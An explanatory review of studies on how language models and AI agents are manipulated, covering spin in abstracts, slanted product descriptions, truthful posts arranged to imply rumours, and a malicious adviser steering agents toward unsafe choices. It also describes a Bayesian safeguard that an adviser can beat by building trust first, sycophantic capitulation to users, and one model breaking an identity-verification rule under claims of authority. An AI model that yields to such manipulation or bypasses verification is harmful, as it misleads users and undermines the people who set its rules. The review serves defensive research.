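Medical researchers sometimes "spin" a disappointing trial by describing it in a way that overstates the treatment's benefits. One trial tested whether adding a new technique to a standard examination helped doctors find precancerous changes in the cervix. They found such changes in 21.8 per cent of women with the technique and 19.9 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published abstract instead gave the figures for women with mildly abnormal test results, 14.4 and 11.4 per cent, and called the increase clinically meaningful.

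Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 models on 30 cancer abstracts containing spin and on versions that earlier researchers had rewritten without it. The models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. On average, spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 points for clinicians and cancer researchers in the earlier study. Spin affected every model more than it affected these experts.

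Many of the models could recognise spin when asked. They classified 67 per cent of the abstracts correctly on average, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97 per cent correctly. But even models that were right more than 80 per cent of the time reacted to spin more than the experts did. The models also passed spin on when they summarised the abstracts in plain language. Other models rated the treatments more highly when the summary came from a spun version.

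These results reflect more than framing in the strict sense, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes added results that the originals had left out, and a reader should respond to those. Some of the spun conclusions also went beyond the data. On 150 abstracts from other fields, which GPT-4o had rewritten, spin raised the ratings less, by 1.99 points.

Asking a model to look for spin before rating the treatment cut the effect of spin on the cancer abstracts from 3.38 to 1.14 points. Telling the model whether the abstract contained spin cut it only to 1.94, but on the larger set of abstracts this helped more than asking the model to look. Asking a model to look for spin can also make it harsher on honest reports. For the cervical trial, it lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating of the spun version from 7 to 4 and of the honest version from 3 to 2.

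Slanted wording can also affect what a model buys. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an online shop where AI agents chose one of eight products. The researchers asked another model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. They then compared the product's market share over 200 purchases before and after the change.

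| Shopping agent | Average change in market share | Largest significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 points | +15.4 (toilet paper) |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points | +21.8 (mousepad) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points | +23.6 (phone cover) |

In three quarters of the 24 combinations of product and agent, the new description made no significant difference. The averages therefore come largely from a few big gains, and a seller can't easily tell in advance which products will benefit. The experiment also doesn't show that the agents made worse choices, because a better description may tell the buyer something useful, and there was no correct answer to compare their purchases with.

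The agents were slightly less likely to choose sponsored products. For a product that would otherwise have a 10 per cent chance of being chosen, a "Sponsored" label reduced that chance to between 7.9 and 8.9 per cent, depending on the agent. The shop's own "Overall Pick" badge raised it to between 19.9 and 42.6 per cent. Many real platforms earn commission on sales, so they too have a reason to influence buyers, but their endorsements may also be informative.

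Claims of prestige can also strongly affect newer models. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), adding an affiliation such as Google DeepMind or MIT reduced the accuracy of Gemini-3-pro's recommendations in academic paper review by 32.5 per cent. The researchers inserted these affiliations, so they tested unsupported claims to authority rather than truthful framing.

### True posts that suggest an unsupported story

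*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing implicature. The experiment used true posts about real events to suggest claims that none of the posts stated. One set of posts, about the siege of a Sydney café, said that hostages were visible through the windows and that 13 people had been counted. A model that read them concluded that there were 13 hostages. The inference is natural because a cooperative speaker who gives a number in a report about hostages is normally counting hostages. John relies on the same expectation of relevance when Mary tells him about Gabe's flu.

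Hu and colleagues had a team of AI agents create the posts. One agent gathered true material that pointed towards a chosen rumour, another arranged it into a series of posts, and a third checked the posts against the sources and asked for revisions. The model under test read the posts and reported its conclusions without knowing which rumour they were meant to support. It then judged whether the posts supported that rumour.

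The researchers repeated this for 1,090 rumours about six events. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours, often after expressing high confidence in their own reading of the events. Careful arrangement greatly increased acceptance. For rumours about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the acceptance rate was 77.0 per cent with the full team, compared with 26.8 per cent with a single agent working from one prompt.

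When five copies of a model voted, the majority still accepted 59.6 to 75.0 per cent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate judge that saw both the posts and the five reports accepted 57.7 to 69.5 per cent. The copies had all read the same posts, so their agreement added no new evidence.

In a further test with six models, the researchers removed the post that, when read alone, most increased a model's belief in the rumour. The model then stopped accepting the rumour in 15.5 per cent of the sets of posts, compared with 4.8 per cent when they removed another post at random. But inserting the influential post into ordinary reports about the same event did not consistently increase belief, so its effect depended on the surrounding posts.

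Accepting the rumour counted as an error because no single post established it, but some of the inferences were reasonable. For example, posts reporting that a flight's radar signal was lost and giving the time 9:39 are good evidence, though not proof, that the signal was lost at 9:39. The models were also judging what the posts supported, not why someone had arranged them that way. The experiment therefore shows that models draw conclusions that truthful speakers can exploit, but it doesn't show whether a model told of the speaker's motive would still draw them.

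As a remedy, Hu and colleagues built a monitor that labels each post according to whether it would establish the claim or only make it more plausible. The monitor raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote a claim but none establishes it. Giving four models the monitor's assessment raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

This improvement probably also led to the model accepting fewer well-founded claims. In the original version of the test, the monitor found a post that established the claim in 6.3 per cent of rumour cases, but in only 38.8 per cent of non-rumour cases. It checks each post separately, so it can miss a claim that several posts establish together. Two thirds of the test cases were rumours, so a model could improve its accuracy just by accepting fewer claims of any kind.

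### Advice from someone with a hidden aim

Recognising motives is only useful if it affects what a model does. *Under the Influence* describes three kinds of task that six models attempted with and without advice:

- finding a safe download of a video game among real websites, some of which carried viruses;
- choosing the best of four real online listings, one of which was a scam;
- choosing which of four proposed changes to a program would fix a security flaw.

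The adviser was another model, GPT-5, which had the right answer and sent a message before every decision. The researchers told GPT-5 either to help the agent or to steer it towards a bad choice. The agents, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, were told only that the messages were suggestions from an outside adviser.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Success without advice | With malicious advice | With helpful advice |
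|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe download | 4 | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online listing | 10 | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Security fix | 10 | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered the average success rate by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. With malicious advice about listings, the agents did slightly worse than random choice among the four.

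The overall pattern is clear, but the results for individual models are imprecise. There were only four download tasks, so each counted for 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest drop in the study, from 75 per cent to zero on these tasks, but this was a difference of only three downloads. Success without advice did not significantly predict success with malicious advice, but 18 combinations of model and task are too few to rule out a moderate connection.

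The researchers then tested whether the agents could tell good advice from bad by asking them to rate the advised action from −1 (would defeat the purpose of the task) to 1 (the best possible step). The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The researchers conclude that the agents followed bad advice because they trusted the adviser too readily, not because they couldn't evaluate it. Similarly, Yun and colleagues found that models could detect spin but were still influenced by it.

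But these averages don't show that an agent rated a particular suggestion as bad and then followed it. The agents may have misjudged the suggestions that misled them. Asking for a rating could also make an agent think harder than it otherwise would. The explanation is still plausible, because such ratings were useful when the researchers built them into a safeguard.

The malicious adviser could lie or describe real features in a misleadingly favourable light. One message presented a car as a bargain at half the price of similar cars, when the low price should have been a warning. The experiment doesn't separate these methods, so it tests trust in general rather than implicature.

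### A safeguard based on Bayes' rule

The researchers' safeguard, which they call a vigilance harness, keeps the adviser's arguments away from the agent's reasoning. The model answers three separate questions: which action the adviser recommends, how good that action would be, and what the model would do without any advice. It answers the second question without seeing the adviser's message, giving a rating $v$ between −1 and 1.

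The harness also keeps an estimate, $\lambda$, of how far the adviser can be relied on, which starts at 0.5. Bayes' rule turns each rating into a probability $P$ that the adviser is benevolent:

$$P = \frac{(1+v)\lambda}{(1+v)\lambda + (1-v)(1-\lambda)}.$$

The harness then moves its estimate part of the way towards $P$, and moves further when the rating is more extreme:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.5\,|v|\,(P-\lambda).$$

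If the adviser and the model recommend different actions, the harness follows the adviser only when $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ exceeds $\tau$, an estimate of how often the model succeeds on its own. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.7 and the model rates the adviser's first suggestion at 0.8. Then $P$ is 0.9 and $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ is 0.66, so the harness keeps the model's own choice despite the high rating. The rating would have to exceed about 0.89 for the harness to follow the adviser.

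The researchers compared the harness with a simple warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if it believed the advice was correct.

| Remedy | Success with malicious advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| No advice at all | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The harness removes most of the harm from malicious advice, but also most of the benefit of helpful advice. As in the shampoo example, whether this is worthwhile depends on how many speakers are manipulative. On these averages, an unprotected agent does best if fewer than about 32 per cent of advisers are malicious, and an agent that ignores all advice does best if more than about 39 per cent are. The harness is best only between these figures, and the warning is never best. The exact limits are uncertain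 because there were so few tasks.

A less suspicious setting works much better on some tasks. The researchers also tried fixing $\tau$ at 0.5. When there is only one decision to make, the harness then follows the adviser whenever the model rates the suggestion above zero. On the listings and security fixes together, agents succeeded about 97 per cent of the time with helpful advice and 57 per cent with malicious advice, compared with 95 and 31 per cent without the harness. On these tasks, agents could therefore reject many bad suggestions and still benefit from good ones.

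On the download tasks, the same setting reduced success with helpful advice from 83 to 33 per cent. The models had rated even the right websites at only 0.05 on average, perhaps because so many of the sites looked dangerous. A model that relies on its own ratings will reject good advice it can't recognise, so how much good advice a vigilant model rejects depends on how well it can judge the content of what people tell it.

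An adviser could also exploit the harness by building up trust first, as the housemate could with the vigilant owner. After three suggestions that the model rates at 1, $\lambda$ reaches 0.94. If the model then rates the next suggestion at −0.6, $\lambda$ falls only to 0.89. This is still well above a $\tau$ of 0.7, so the harness follows advice that the model rated as bad. The malicious adviser in the experiment tried to mislead from the start, so the results don't show how much this weakness matters.

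### Resisting manipulation without refusing correction

A model that never changes its answers can't be manipulated, but it can't be corrected either. *Correction or Manipulation?* measures how seven models respond to both kinds of influence. The models first answered questions, and a simulated user then pressed them to replace right answers with wrong ones and wrong answers with right ones, using the same kinds of pressure in both cases.

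Let $H$ be the share of correct challenges that a model accepts and $F$ the share of incorrect ones. The researchers measured how well a model tells them apart by

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that gives way equally often in both cases scores 0, and one that accepts 80 per cent of correct challenges and 20 per cent of incorrect ones scores about 1.7.

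Two versions of GPT-6 Luna scored between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to the user in at least 96 per cent of cases, whether the user was right or wrong, so its score means little. When the user cited a textbook that the model couldn't consult, five of the seven models gave in much more readily than when the user simply disagreed, and four became worse at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones. More forceful wording usually made little difference.

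The researchers instructed three of the models to change an answer only if an argument or fact held up when re-examined. The instruction had a large effect on Llama when the user claimed to be an authority.

| Llama 3.3 70B, user claims authority | Gives way to a wrong user | Gives way to a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 97% | 99% |
| Instruction to demand evidence | 11% | 38% |

The instruction also stopped Llama from accepting most valid corrections. An evaluation that counted only successful manipulation would miss this and rate the instruction as an excellent remedy. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, then on these figures the instruction helps only when more than about 41 per cent of challenges are wrong. It made GPT-6 Luna less likely to accept challenges but no better at telling valid ones from wrong ones, and it hardly changed how often the smallest Ministral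 model accepted them.

Models did much better when they had something reliable to check. In another experiment, the same seven models worked as customer-support agents and were told to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Simulated users pressed them to make the change anyway, for example by claiming authority. Five models, including Llama, never broke this rule in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98 per cent of requests from verified users. The smallest Ministral model broke it in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of which involved a claim of authority.

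The test was easier than it might have been, because the researchers generally kept only scenarios that a model had handled correctly without pressure. Still, Llama never changed an account without confirmation, although it abandoned nearly every correct answer when a user objected. The support agents didn't have to judge whether a user was honest, because the system message specified whether they should act.
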